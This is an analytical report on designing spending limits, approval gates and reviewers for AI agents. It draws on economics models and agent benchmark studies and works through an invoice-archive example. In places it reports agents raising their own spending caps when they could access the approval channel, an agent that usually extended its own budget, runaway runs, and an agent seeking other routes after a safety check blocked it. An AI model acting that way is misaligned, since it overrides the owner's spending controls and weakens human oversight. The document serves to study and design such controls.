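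Setting up an A-corp wouldn't remove the need for a limit, either. An owner who put $500 into one would be setting a hard limit, much like a prepaid card, and would still need a bank to hold the money. The main difference is that the agent could decide what to do with the $500. That would suit an independent business better than a company that wants its archive indexed.

### Keeping the approval channel separate

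Whoever holds the limit needs a way to change it that the agent can't use. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that agents often raised their own spending caps when they could access the approval channel. They concluded that approvals must come through a trusted channel that the agent can't access or forge.

Whoever holds the limit should give approvals through a channel the agent doesn't control. A bank's independence offers little protection if its customer approves requests through something the agent controls. A manager can be a good holder if they use a separate device that the agent has no access to. The separate channel should cover anything that loosens the limit, including raising the amount, adding a payee or restarting a paused run.

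AP2's approval screen, the Trusted Surface, partly meets this requirement because no language model may run it. But one company may fill all five AP2 roles, including the agent, the approval screen and the supplier of payment details. So even if the screen is separate software from the agent, it could belong to a company that earns more when the user approves.

For the archive, no single holder is good enough, so the company should divide responsibility for the limit. The finance department could set the $500 total and keep the right to raise it. The model company and the cloud provider could each enforce part of it, and a wallet could hold the $120 for the register until the manager approves the purchase. Each holder would then control something it can stop, and the manager, who knows what the register is for, would decide whether to buy it.

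### When the holder is the problem

A third-party holder adds a system that can break. If it goes down, the agent must either stop work that may be within the limit or carry on without a limit. Stopping is usually safer for payments, but idle machines still cost money, so the agent should be able to save its work and shut them down without the holder's permission. The company may also have no claim against the holder if the limit fails. For example, Visa's terms for its business payment controls disclaim liability if the controls fail to block a transaction or fail to allow one.

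The holder's own interests can make a limit too loose or too strict. A company that earns fees from spending has a reason to set generous limits, while one that fears losing customers or deposits has a reason to refuse too much. TechRadar reports that Citi's customers bear the losses from outside agents but face no extra liability when they use the bank's own AI tools. Citi may have set this rule because it trusts software it has tested, but the rule also steers customers towards its own products, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason matters more.

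Power over agents could also end up with very few companies. JPMorgan, the largest American credit card issuer by purchase volume, has been blocking agents that customers have given their card details, according to Mint. National Law Review reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's assistant Muse, and that Delta and Yelp have shut out agents. Each company may have good reasons, but customers have few ways to object when the main bank or shop refuses their agent. FBT Gibbons expects antitrust law will eventually have to deal with the conditions payment companies set.

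Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are planning a common system for checking agents, so that an agent registered with one wouldn't have to register again with the others. This would make it easier for a small developer's agent to pay in many places. Realtid's *Betaljättarnas drag* reports that each network would keep its own approval and risk checks. A refusal by one therefore wouldn't automatically bind the others, but if they came to rely on the same shared judgement, one mistaken refusal could shut an agent out of most shops at once. The companies have not yet published a timetable or a technical specification, or said who would be liable for a wrong purchase.

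## How tight should a limit be when the need is not known in advance?

Whoever holds the archive agent's limit still has to set it without knowing whether the job will need $300, $500 or $900. A tighter limit stops a runaway run earlier, so the company loses less, but it is also more likely to stop sound work on poor scans before it is finished.

Economists call this a trade-off between commitment, which removes options in advance, and flexibility, which leaves them open for someone who will know more later. Most of the research concerns people who save too little and managers who spend too much. Its answers are fairly exact, but some of its assumptions don't fit an AI agent.

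### Temptation and real needs

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a person who divides money between spending now and saving for later. Beforehand, the person expects that a real need may arise that makes spending now more worthwhile, and that they will be tempted to spend too much whether or not it does.

Let c be the amount spent now, k the amount saved, and θ the strength of the need, which averages 1. Looking ahead, the person wants to make

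θU(c) + W(k)

as large as possible, where U and W measure the satisfaction from spending now and later. When the moment comes, they maximise

θU(c) + βW(k)

instead, where β is above 0 and at most 1. The lower β is, the less the future counts and the stronger the temptation.

The problem is hard because only the person learns the need, θ, and a tempted person will exaggerate it. If an outsider could verify the need, a contract could name the right amount for each case. It would be best to fix the amount in advance if the person never had unforeseen needs, and to set no restriction if they were never tempted.

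With two possible needs, the answer depends on how far apart they are. Suppose θ is either 0.8 or 1.2, a ratio of two-thirds. If β is below two-thirds, the person should allow themselves a single amount whichever need arises, because temptation outweighs the difference in need. If β is higher, they should allow two amounts. When β is close enough to 1, those can be exactly the amounts they would have planned.

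When needs vary continuously, a tempted person with need θ behaves like an untempted person with need θ/β. Suppose needs range from 0.5 to 1.5 and β is 0.8. Anyone whose need is above 1.2 wants to spend more than even the greatest need would justify, so the best rule holds all of them to the same amount. Amador and colleagues prove that such a ceiling on spending, or equivalently a floor on saving, is always part of the best rule.

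The best ceiling actually starts to bind at a lower need, θₚ, which satisfies

θₚ/β = the average need among people with needs of θₚ or more.

If needs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, θₚ is 1, because the average of the needs from 1 to 1.5 is 1.25, which equals 1/0.8. The table shows this calculation for a person with $1,000 and logarithmic U and W.

| Need (θ) | Planned spending | Spending with no cap | Spending with the best cap |
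|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $333 | $385 | $385 |
| 1.0 | $500 | $556 | $556 |
| 1.25 | $556 | $610 | $556 |
| 1.5 | $600 | $652 | $556 |

The $556 cap is too generous for a need of 1 and too strict for a need of 1.5, but it is right for the average need among the people it restricts. Half of all people reach it, so a cap can bind often without being too tight. The best cap falls to $536 with stronger temptation (β = 0.7) and rises to $577 with weaker temptation (β = 0.9).

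A cap by itself is the best possible rule only if large needs don't become rare too quickly. Let F(θ) be the share of people with needs up to θ, and f(θ) the density of needs at θ. The condition is that

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

must not fall as θ rises towards θₚ. At β = 0.8, the density may drop by up to about 6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in need. Many common distributions meet this condition, and almost all do when temptation is weak.

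A rule that also forbids a middle range of amounts, say $400 to $450, shows where the condition comes from. People who would have chosen an amount in that range must move down to $400 or up to $450. Moving down corrects their overspending and moving up makes it worse, so the gap helps only if far more people move down. That happens when needs are heavily concentrated at the lower end of the range.

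The archive's needs fall at three separate levels, and in such cases gaps between the permitted budgets can help. The company might do better to offer budgets of exactly $300, $500 and $900 than to let the agent choose any sum up to $900. An agent that wanted a little more than $300 would then have to justify $500.

The result also assumes that needs have an upper bound. If very large needs are common enough, the best rule can be to have no cap. For the archive, the bound is $2,000, because that is what the index is worth and the company should never plan to spend more than that on it.

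Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a government that knows how much public services are needed but values spending on them more than its citizens do. Under the same condition, citizens should impose a simple spending cap. This case resembles the archive more than the saver's case does, because one party is spending another's money.

### When the spender can ask for more

Firms usually give a division a budget and let its manager apply for more. *The Capital Budgeting Process, Incentives, and Information* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) explains this practice as a response to managers who know more than headquarters about their division's projects and want to spend more on them than headquarters would. In its model, as *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) summarises it, the manager starts with a spending allocation and can increase it only by risking an audit.

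The result is cheaper than auditing every project, but Harris and Raviv find that firms can still invest too little when capital is very productive and too much when it isn't. A $500 limit on the archive would have a similar effect. An agent with clean files would have $200 more than it needs, while one with poor scans would be $400 short unless someone approved an extension. A later paper, *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998), concludes that headquarters should delegate more when investigations are more expensive.

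Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add audits to a general version of the cap model. If an audit is cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. The spender may choose any amount up to the cap. A spender who needs much more can ask for an audit and then receives the amount the audit shows to be right. A spender who needs only slightly more has to stay at the cap, because the extra spending isn't worth the cost of an audit.

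Auditing everyone is never best, no matter how little audits cost. Auditing large requests already keeps people with small needs from claiming large ones, so the holder doesn't need to audit small requests. When audits cost more, it can be better to audit only medium-sized requests and approve the largest without an audit, at a fixed amount. But this works only if the holder sticks to decisions that look wasteful once the facts are known. Holders who can't promise that should use the escape clause if they audit at all.

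Escape clauses are common both inside and outside firms. Halac and Yared mention salespeople who may offer discounts up to a certain percentage but need a supervisor's approval for larger ones. They also mention Germany, which tightened the escape clause in its public borrowing rules. Until 2010, the government could exceed the limit if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a condition open to argument. The later clause covers natural disasters and emergencies outside the government's control, and requires parliament to approve a repayment plan. The archive company could be equally specific and allow an extension to $900 only if, say, more than half of a random sample of pages are poor scans.

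A company that runs many jobs can also use a budget that refills over time. Malenko studies a manager who receives a stream of projects over the years and finds that, under certain conditions, headquarters should give the manager a spending account, top it up at a steady rate, and audit only projects above a set size. Headquarters pays for the audited projects separately, even when the account could have covered them. The account encourages restraint because every dollar the manager spends today is unavailable for a later project. A project that has passed an audit doesn't need that restraint, so charging it to the account would only leave less money for later projects.

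### Limits that always rise

Extensions create a problem if everyone expects them. The economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" to describe how state-owned firms in socialist economies could overspend because they expected the state to cover their losses. He returned to the subject in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003).

A limit can become soft even if the holder makes a sensible decision each time. Suppose a department wants an index that will cost $2,300 and be worth $2,000. Nobody should approve it. But if the department asks for $500, spends it and then reveals the true cost, the company can get an index worth $2,000 for another $1,800. It should now pay, since the first $500 is gone either way. The company ends up $300 worse off than if it had never started, and other departments learn that a low first estimate gets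 a project approved.

To prevent this, the company has to refuse some extensions that would be worth granting on their own. Refusing is easier if someone set the maximum beforehand and the person under pressure can't change it. A firm limit can still have an escape clause, as long as the clause has conditions that some requests fail and a maximum of its own.

### Is an AI agent like a division manager?

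The agent resembles a division manager in three ways. It learns the state of the files before the company does, much as a manager knows the division's projects. It tends to spend more, at least if it is like the agent in Ramp Labs' test, which usually extended its own budget when it had the choice. And the company can't easily pay it to be frugal, which is why these models use limits and audits instead of bonuses.

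But the models assume a spender who wants something and chooses the best way to get it. A tempted saver spends somewhat too much, and more when the need is greater, whereas a runaway agent may spend everything it can reach, regardless of what the job needs. The cap in the savings example reduces moderate overspending by the half of people who reach it, while the archive's cap mostly guards against rare but very large overspending.

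Audits also deter AI agents much less than they deter managers. In the models of firms, an audit works partly because a manager who expects it won't lie. Halac and Yared assume that an audit always reveals the truth and that the holder can punish anyone the audit catches. An agent stuck in a loop doesn't weigh its chances of getting caught, and an agent that remembers nothing from one job to the next won't save its allowance for later, as Malenko's manager would. An audit of an agent therefore has to justify its expense mainly by catching bad runs.

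The company has one advantage over a firm's headquarters in that it can at least partly verify the agent's need. It can't observe how badly a person wants to spend, but it can open the archive and look at some pages, so the limit can depend on the need. This helps because agents forecast their own costs poorly and may not know what they need even when they report it honestly.

The original model of temptation fits the manager better than the agent, because the manager may give in on Thursday when the index is due on Friday. The idea of a soft budget also fits people better than the agent, because the employees who choose the agent's jobs can learn that the finance department always pays.

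### How strict a limit do people choose?

Experiments on people's savings offer some guidance for cases where the manager is the one who needs restraining. In *Self Control and Commitment*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2015) gave 1,045 American adults $50, $100 or $500 to divide between accounts. One account allowed withdrawals at any time after the first week. The others restricted withdrawals until a date the participant chose, up to a year away, either by charging a 10 or 20 per cent penalty or by forbidding them.

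Participants put nearly half their money in the restricted account when it paid the same interest as the unrestricted one, and a quarter even when it paid slightly less. A person without self-control problems would have no reason to lock money away on those terms. Participants also preferred stricter accounts. The 20 per cent penalty attracted more money than the 10 per cent one, and the ban attracted the most. When participants could choose between an account with a ban and one with a 10 per cent penalty, they put twice as much in the one with the ban.

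But stricter accounts drew no more money than lenient ones when the restricted accounts paid more interest than the unrestricted one. Beshears and colleagues think the higher rate also attracted people who had no self-control problem, or didn't know they had one, and who saw strictness only as a drawback. The experiment measured what people wanted when they opened the account. The researchers also described the restricted account as a way to reach savings goals, which may have made it more appealing.

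Field experiments in poorer countries have had more mixed results. According to Beshears and colleagues, people in a Kenyan experiment were more likely to use a savings box if they kept the key themselves than if a research officer held it. The officer's box also came with a rule that the savings had to be spent on preventive health products, so people may have disliked the rule more than the loss of the key. Karlan and Linden's *Loose knots* compared two versions of a school savings account in Uganda, a strict one that paid out in vouchers for school supplies and a flexible one that paid out in cash. More pupils used the cash version. They seem to have valued having their savings locked away, but not being limited in what they could buy with them.

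People can choose a commitment and still fail to keep it. For *When Commitment Fails*, John (2015) worked with a bank in the Philippines and 913 people in low-income areas. The bank offered half of them an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty, paid to charity, if they stopped. Customers chose the size of the penalty. Of those offered the account, 27 per cent (about 120 people) took it, and 55 per cent of these customers defaulted. Their penalties of 150 to 300 pesos were about a day's wage.

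By their target dates, people offered the account, including those who turned it down, had still increased their bank savings by an average of 585 pesos more than the control group. But almost every customer either completed the plan or stopped right after the opening deposit. John takes this as evidence against bad luck as the main reason people stopped, since accidents would have interrupted them at all stages.

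John suspects the penalties were too small. Four in five customers chose the lowest one allowed. A weak penalty can be worse than none, because a person who breaks the commitment anyway pays the penalty and still misses the goal. People who were more aware of their self-control problems were less likely to open the account, but also less likely to default if they did.

The same bank offered another quarter of the sample an account that only restricted withdrawals. It was more popular, with 42 per cent accepting, but 79 per cent of those customers never made another deposit. Some of them had chosen to lock the account until they reached a target amount, so their first deposit was stuck there indefinitely.

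A ban on raising a manager's spending cap before a certain date looks more reliable than a small penalty for raising it. A confirmation screen or a note to the finance department is like the minimum penalty, in that it annoys the manager and probably changes nothing. The ban should expire so that a forgotten rule doesn't block next year's work. But these experiments concern people's own savings, with no deadline set by an employer, and a manager who would lose a $2,000 index has a much better reason to break a commitment than someone tempted by a purchase.

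### The best cap for the archive

The archive company can calculate how tight its cap should be if it guesses some probabilities. Suppose half of such jobs need $300, 30 per cent need $500 and 20 per cent need $900. A finished index is worth $2,000. An unfinished one is worth nothing, and a job stopped at its cap has still spent the full amount. Suppose also that 5 per cent of runs are runaways, which spend the entire cap or, if there is no cap, $20,000 before someone notices.

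For the $500 cap, a sound job earns $1,700 if the files are clean, earns $1,500 if there are some scans and loses $500 if the scans are poor. That averages $1,200. The expected net value is therefore

0.95 × $1,200 − 0.05 × $500 = $1,115.

| Cap | Sound jobs that finish | Average value of a sound job | Loss on a runaway | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 50% | $700 | $300 | $650 |
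| $500 | 80% | $1,200 | $500 | $1,115 |
| $900 | 100% | $1,520 | $900 | $1,399 |
| None | 100% | $1,520 | $20,000 | $444 |

Having some cap matters most. Even the $300 cap, which stops half of all sound jobs, does better than no cap. Among the caps, the loosest does best by a wide margin. Raising the limit from $500 to $900 turns a $500 loss into a $1,100 gain on sound jobs with poor scans. These make up 19 per cent of all jobs, so the gain averages $304 per job. The higher limit also adds $400 to the cost of each runaway, which averages $20 per job. The $900 cap would still be better than the $500 cap if only about one sound job in 75 needed it.

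Setting the cap too high also loses less money than setting it too low. A $2,000 cap, equal to the value of the index, is worth $1,344, only $55 less than the best cap, while the $500 cap is worth $284 less than the best. A company that knows little about its costs should therefore probably start from the value of the finished job rather than its estimate of the bill.

A cap set between two others can be worse than both. A $700 cap, worth $1,067, finishes no more jobs than a $500 cap, and each job it stops has wasted another $200. If costs come in lumps, the cap should be just high enough to cover one lump, with a small margin for errors in the estimate.

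The company could also inspect the files first and set the cap to match. With perfect knowledge of the files, it would lose $480 on an average runaway instead of $900, which raises the expected value by $21, to $1,420. The inspection is therefore worth at most $21, or about 20 minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour. A quick look at a sample of pages might pay for itself, but a full survey of the archive wouldn't.

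### Adding a reviewer

Suppose the agent must stop at $500 and ask before it can continue to $900. Each review costs $20, and the reviewer approves every sound request. Requests come from the 19 per cent of jobs that are sound but expensive and the 5 per cent that are runaways, so reviews cost $4.80 per job on average. If the reviewer catches a share q of the runaways, the expected net value is

$1,394.20 + $20 × q.

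The gate is better for the company than the plain $900 cap only if q, the share of runaways the reviewer catches, is above 24 per cent. A reviewer who caught 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, would leave the company about $2 worse off per job. Even with a perfect reviewer, the company would gain only $15 per job, because the cap already limits the damage from a runaway to $900.

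Wrong refusals can easily cancel that gain. Each one turns a $1,100 profit into a $500 loss. If the reviewer refuses 5 per cent of sound requests, the gate is no better than the plain cap, even when it catches every runaway. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused more than 5 per cent of good requests, whichever screen they used. Checks between instalments carry the same risk.

The gate needs to be combined with the $900 maximum. Suppose the agent could ask for another $400 as often as it liked, and the reviewer always agreed. Under this soft budget constraint, a runaway would reach $20,000 after 49 reviews, and the expected value would be about $391. That is lower than with no cap, since the company pays for the reviews as well as the runaway. A reviewer who caught 13.6 per cent of runaways at each request would raise the expected value to about $1,281, but a fixed $900 cap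 with no reviewer would still be better.

If a person makes every purchase and starts every machine, and runaways therefore cost nothing, the expected value is $1,444 minus the cost of the labour. This full restriction beats the $900 cap only if the labour costs less than $45 a job, or 45 minutes at $60 an hour. Buying the register and starting five blocks of machine time might take five minutes for each of the six steps, or $30 in all. But that leaves out any delay, and runaways could still cost something, because the agent uses tokens to make its proposals and a busy employee could start several useless blocks before noticing a problem.

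### How the runaway rate changes the ranking

The 5 per cent runaway rate is a guess, and the right design depends on it, so the next table repeats the calculation for four rates. It assumes that a reviewer catches half of runaways and that each job needs an hour of labour ($60) under full restriction.

| Design | 1% runaways | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 cap | $690 | $650 | $500 | $200 |
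| $500 cap | $1,183 | $1,115 | $860 | $350 |
| $900 cap | $1,496 | $1,399 | $1,036 | $310 |
| No cap | $1,305 | $444 | −$2,784 | −$9,240 |
| Gate at $500, up to $900 | $1,494 | $1,404 | $1,069 | $398 |
| Full restriction | $1,445 | $1,384 | $1,156 | $700 |

When 1 per cent of jobs run away, the plain $900 cap is best, because there are too few runaways to justify checking anything. At 5 per cent, the gate is slightly better. Full restriction becomes the best option at about 8 per cent and is far better by 20 per cent, when one job in five would otherwise waste money. If labour cost only $30, full restriction would already be best at 5 per cent.

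A reviewer is also more valuable when runaways are more common. If r is the runaway rate and q is the share of runaways the reviewer catches, the gate beats the $900 cap when q is above 0.04 + 0.01/r. At a runaway rate of 1 per cent, the reviewer would have to catch more than 104 per cent of runaways, which is impossible. At 10 per cent, the threshold is only 14 per cent, and the catch rate measured in Anthropic's experiment is very nearly high enough.

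The best plain cap changes much less. The $900 cap beats the $500 cap until 44 per cent of runs are runaways. The $500 cap is then better up to about 71 per cent, beyond which the company would do best not to use the agent. The $300 cap is not the best choice at any runaway rate. Having no cap beats the $500 cap when fewer than 1.6 per cent of runs are runaways, which may be why some companies with reliable agents see little need for limits. But it never beats the $900 cap, because no sound job needs more than $900.

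A company will take a long time to learn its own runaway rate. If the true rate is 5 per cent, it still has an 8 per cent chance of seeing no runaways in its first 50 jobs. Choosing the wrong option among the $900 cap, the gate and full restriction costs little while runaways are rare, because their costs are within about $50 of one another at both 1 and 5 per cent. A $500 cap that cannot be extended costs $284 to $313 a job over the same range.

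## How much legitimate work do limits and gates cost?

The $500 cap looked expensive for the archive company because it would stop sound work on poor scans. But that calculation used invented probabilities. A real company would have to measure how much good work its own controls prevent.

Limits and gates can harm legitimate work in three ways. A limit can stop work that should have continued, a gate can delay work while the agent waits for an answer, and an agent that is short of money may finish the job by a cheaper and worse method. For example, the archive agent might read each poor scan once instead of three times and guess the supplier's name. The company would notice on Friday if the index were missing, but it might not notice wrong names for months.

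| Harm | How to measure it | Misleading shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| False stop | Rerun a sample of stopped jobs without the limit and count how many finish | Counting every stop as a lost success |
| Delay | Compare the time from start to finish with and without the gate | Timing only the approver's reading |
| Distortion | Have someone grade finished work from both budgets without knowing which is which | Counting only whether the job finished |

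Counting the runs that a limit stops overstates how much legitimate work is lost, because many of those runs would have failed anyway. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems. But a much larger token budget hardly raised its success rate.

### Coding with and without limits

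*Agent Contracts* ran the same 70 programming problems with and without limits. One agent wrote the code, and a second tested it and approved it or sent it back for another round.

| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds allowed | 6 | 3 |
| Token budget | None | 50,000 |
| Average rounds used | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Problems solved | 42 (60.0%) | 37 (52.9%) |

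The limits cut token use by 90 per cent and made it much more predictable. The standard deviation fell from about 73,000 tokens to about 3,200, so a few very large runs must have accounted for much of the original average.

The difference in success was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If the limits had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 13 per cent of the time. The limits may still have reduced success. Working back from the p-value gives a 95 per cent interval from about 2 percentage points higher success with the limits to about 16 points lower. If the limits truly lowered success by 7 points, an experiment on 70 problems would reach significance only about one time in three. Detecting that loss four times in five would take about 240 problems.

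The 7-point loss, if real, could easily outweigh the saving. The limits saved about 31,000 tokens per problem, worth at most $1.25 at the archive's prices. That saving would exceed the loss only if a solved problem were worth less than about $17.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of a token cap. The limited agents had half as many rounds, and their prompts showed how much of their budget they had used. On average they used only 7 per cent of their 50,000 tokens, so the cap can rarely have stopped them. Most of the saving probably came from having fewer rounds or different prompts.

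### Puzzles, research and crisis messages

*Agent Contracts* also gave a model 50 logic puzzles under three sets of limits. The last column below assumes that all timed-out runs counted as unsolved.

| Reasoning effort | Time limit | Solved | Timed out | Solved, of those that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 seconds | 70% | 26% | 95% |
| Low | 60 seconds | 76% | 14% | 88% |
| Medium | 90 seconds | 86% | 10% | 96% |

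The solve rate on the puzzles was 16 percentage points lower at the tightest setting than at the loosest, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Almost all of that gap came from runs that hit the time limit. Among runs that finished in time, the two settings did about equally well, so most of the harm came from cutting off legitimate runs, with little sign of worse answers. A longer time limit might have recovered much of the loss without any extra reasoning.

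In the 50 research runs described earlier, the monitor halted one sub-agent. *Agent Contracts* calls it a runaway, but the agent never continued, so the halt might equally have been a false stop. The quality of the reports varied much less with limits than without, but the difference was small when one unlimited run that failed badly was excluded.

A limit can occasionally help an agent finish a job. In 24 crisis-communication exercises, agents with a limit on rounds and a stated quality target used 23 per cent fewer tokens, with no clear change in quality. In one exercise, the agent without limits got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted anything, while the agent with limits finished.

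### Which jobs need the larger budget?

A fixed cap hurts long jobs most. In *Odysseys* (2026), agents attempted 200 web tasks that involved several sites, such as comparing surgeons and recording them in a spreadsheet. With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 98 per cent of the easy tasks, 72 per cent of the medium ones and 11 per cent of the hard ones. Doubling the limit to 200 steps raised its overall success rate from 44.5 to 76.5 per cent. The first 100 steps cost about $2.50 a task. If the next 100 cost no more than that, the additional completed tasks cost less than $8 each.

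A larger budget helps only an agent that can do the job. On 76 of the hard tasks, Opus 4.6's success rate rose from about 10 to 65 per cent with the extra steps. The much smaller Qwen 3.5-9B finished one task within 100 steps and no others by 200. Models newer than Opus 4.6 may need fewer steps, but people will presumably also give them longer jobs.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that the minimum number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. AISI has found this pattern only in cybersecurity and software, and individual tasks vary a lot. Still, a company that sets the same token limit for every job should expect to stop its longest jobs first. It would do better to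 base each limit on how long the work would take an employee.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured what six models gained when their budgets exceeded the usual level for each test.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
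| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on the software tests improved little because the tests' usual budgets were already generous. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two tests by about 25 per cent. A cap of 16 million tokens would therefore have barely lowered these models' performance, while a cap of 1 million would have lowered it a lot. HealthBench scores did not improve at all, even though its usual budget was small. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

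A company would probably gain less than the table shows. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, and in half the runs they told the model whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

### Gradual losses and cliffs

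Tightening a cap can lower the success rate gradually across a mixed set of tasks, even though each task has something close to a threshold budget below which it usually fails. On its cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each halving should subtract about the same number. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* finds that the tokens needed to solve any one task vary fairly little on a logarithmic scale. The overall curve is smooth because it combines many tasks with different thresholds.

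A company with varied work therefore loses a few more jobs each time it lowers its cap, while a company that repeats one kind of job may lose almost none until a single reduction stops nearly all of them. The archive is closer to the second case, because lowering its cap from $900 to $850 would stop every job with poor scans.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long software projects, compared runs of the same task by token use. The fifth of runs that used the most tokens succeeded 8.3 per cent of the time, against 11.3 per cent for the fifth that used the fewest. A cap that cut off the fifth using the most tokens would mostly stop failures, but it would also lose about one success in six, assuming the success rates of the other runs lie between those two figures.

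Starting again can also be a better use of money than continuing. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that at the largest budgets, agents gained less from a longer session than they would have from repeated independent attempts. This is a reason to cap each session and keep some money for another attempt. Repeated attempts work best when someone can easily tell which one succeeded, as with code that has tests. For the archive, a fresh attempt makes sense only if it keeps the entries already finished.

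### Stopped runs without the stop

The most direct test of false stops, *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026), used jobs much like the archive job. Agents had to process between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, for example by extracting details from product listings. Each agent had ten hours and 5 million tokens. It had far too few tokens to have a model read every item, so it had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a program or a small trained model. Ten models each attempted three such jobs twice.

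The token limit stopped 21 of the 60 runs, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. The agents could check their remaining budget at any time and had been told in their instructions that the run would end at the limit.

The researchers then repeated all 21 runs with the budget stated but not enforced. Some results improved greatly. In detecting AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT 5.6 Sol more than doubled its score at extracting product details, but at judging whether products matched shoppers' searches, it still scored only about half as high as when it answered one item at a time.

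Before the reruns, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model achieved when handling one item at a time, and afterwards 47 did. The limit made almost no difference by that standard, but the standard is very demanding. Having Opus 5 judge every product match individually would have cost an estimated $17,273, and a run can become much more useful without reaching that level. The reruns also started from scratch, so luck explains some of the changes.

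Many weak results were unrelated to the limit. For example, one agent built on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read the first 49 lines of a file with millions of lines, mistook them for the whole job and finished with 99 per cent of its tokens unused.

### Cheaper routes

A budget can also push an agent towards a better method. To judge product matches, Opus 5 built a tool that kept about 82 per cent of the score the model would have got by reading every item, at an average cost of $26 instead of $17,273. The archive agent could write a short program to read dates from clean invoices and save its model tokens for the poor scans. A company measuring distortion therefore has to weigh any loss of quality against the money saved.

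But agents often choose poorly when they look for a method that uses fewer tokens. Sonthalia and colleagues compared them with a fixed recipe that spent the same 5 million tokens on labelling examples and then trained a small model on them. In 31 of the 60 runs, the agent did worse than the recipe. Claude Sonnet 5 twice used a small ready-made model without training it and got about a third of its usual score. A larger budget would not have fixed that, since one of those runs left about 4 million tokens unspent.

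Agents under moderate pressure may also give up on work they could finish. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had models attempt six problems with one shared budget. In one test, the models had tools and 80 per cent of the actions they would normally use. The researchers looked at each missed problem that the model had solved when given it separately and that would have fitted into the budget. For four of the six models, the most common reason for these misses was that the agent stopped after partial progress.

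Training an agent to respect budgets can have a similar effect. When Lamb and colleagues trained agents with a harsh penalty they call Gate-Neg, the agents' success within budget averaged 6.0 points below that of the best method at each budget. The gap was 3.3 points when an over-budget success simply earned no reward. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsh penalty made agents hesitant near the limit. But their better-trained agents also learned to save steps in a harmless way, by combining more requests into each step when they had only ten steps than when they had 32.

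A tight cap can also change which agent a company should use. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of office work on a computer, Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks (20.6 per cent). GPT-5.5 completed about 14 per cent but used far fewer tokens, which made it the better choice for a small budget. A company that picks its agent to fit the cap may therefore finish less work.

### Waiting for an answer

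The best-known figure for how much work is lost to gates comes from Anthropic. It reports that Claude Code users on its business plans who let auto mode replace most permission prompts shipped about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Taken literally, the figure would mean that the prompts had been reducing those users' output by a fifth.

That reading is probably too strong. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the users chose auto mode themselves. Those who were already producing more code, or had more routine work to hand over, had more reason to switch. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or value. The prompts interrupted developers dozens or hundreds of times a day, far more often than a sensible spending gate would.

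Auto mode's automated check can also distort an agent's work. At Gusto, a customer that Anthropic features, the check blocked something in about 10 per cent of sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check works without slowing legitimate tasks. But Claude usually looks for another route after a block, and we can't tell from the number of blocks whether that route is as good.

Anthropic's figures and the other approval studies described so far don't measure how long agents wait for spending approval, or how many tasks people abandon because of it. Hossain and colleagues timed decisions, but their volunteers were already looking at the screen. In an office, most of the delay will come from getting the approver's attention.

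A company could measure the time lost waiting for approval from its own records of when the agent asked, when the answer came and whether the agent could do anything useful in between. Suppose the archive manager takes 20 minutes to answer and the agent can't continue without approval. The three requests for clean files add an hour, and the nine for poor scans add three hours. A single request sent after the manager has gone home can add 15 hours, so the company should look at the longest waits as well as the average. It should also count requests that expired unanswered, since some of those jobs may never have been done.

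### A warning before the limit

The simplest way to soften a stop is to warn someone while there is still money left. A fixed point such as 80 per cent of the budget may come too late, because the right one depends on how fast the agent spends and how quickly the approver answers:

warning point = limit − (spending per hour × hours to get an answer).

If the archive agent spends $30 an hour and the manager usually answers within three hours, the warning should come at $410 of the $500 so the agent can keep working while it waits. To cover a 15-hour night, the warning would have to come at $50, which is too early to know much about the files. For overnight work, the company is better off deciding on the extension before everyone leaves.

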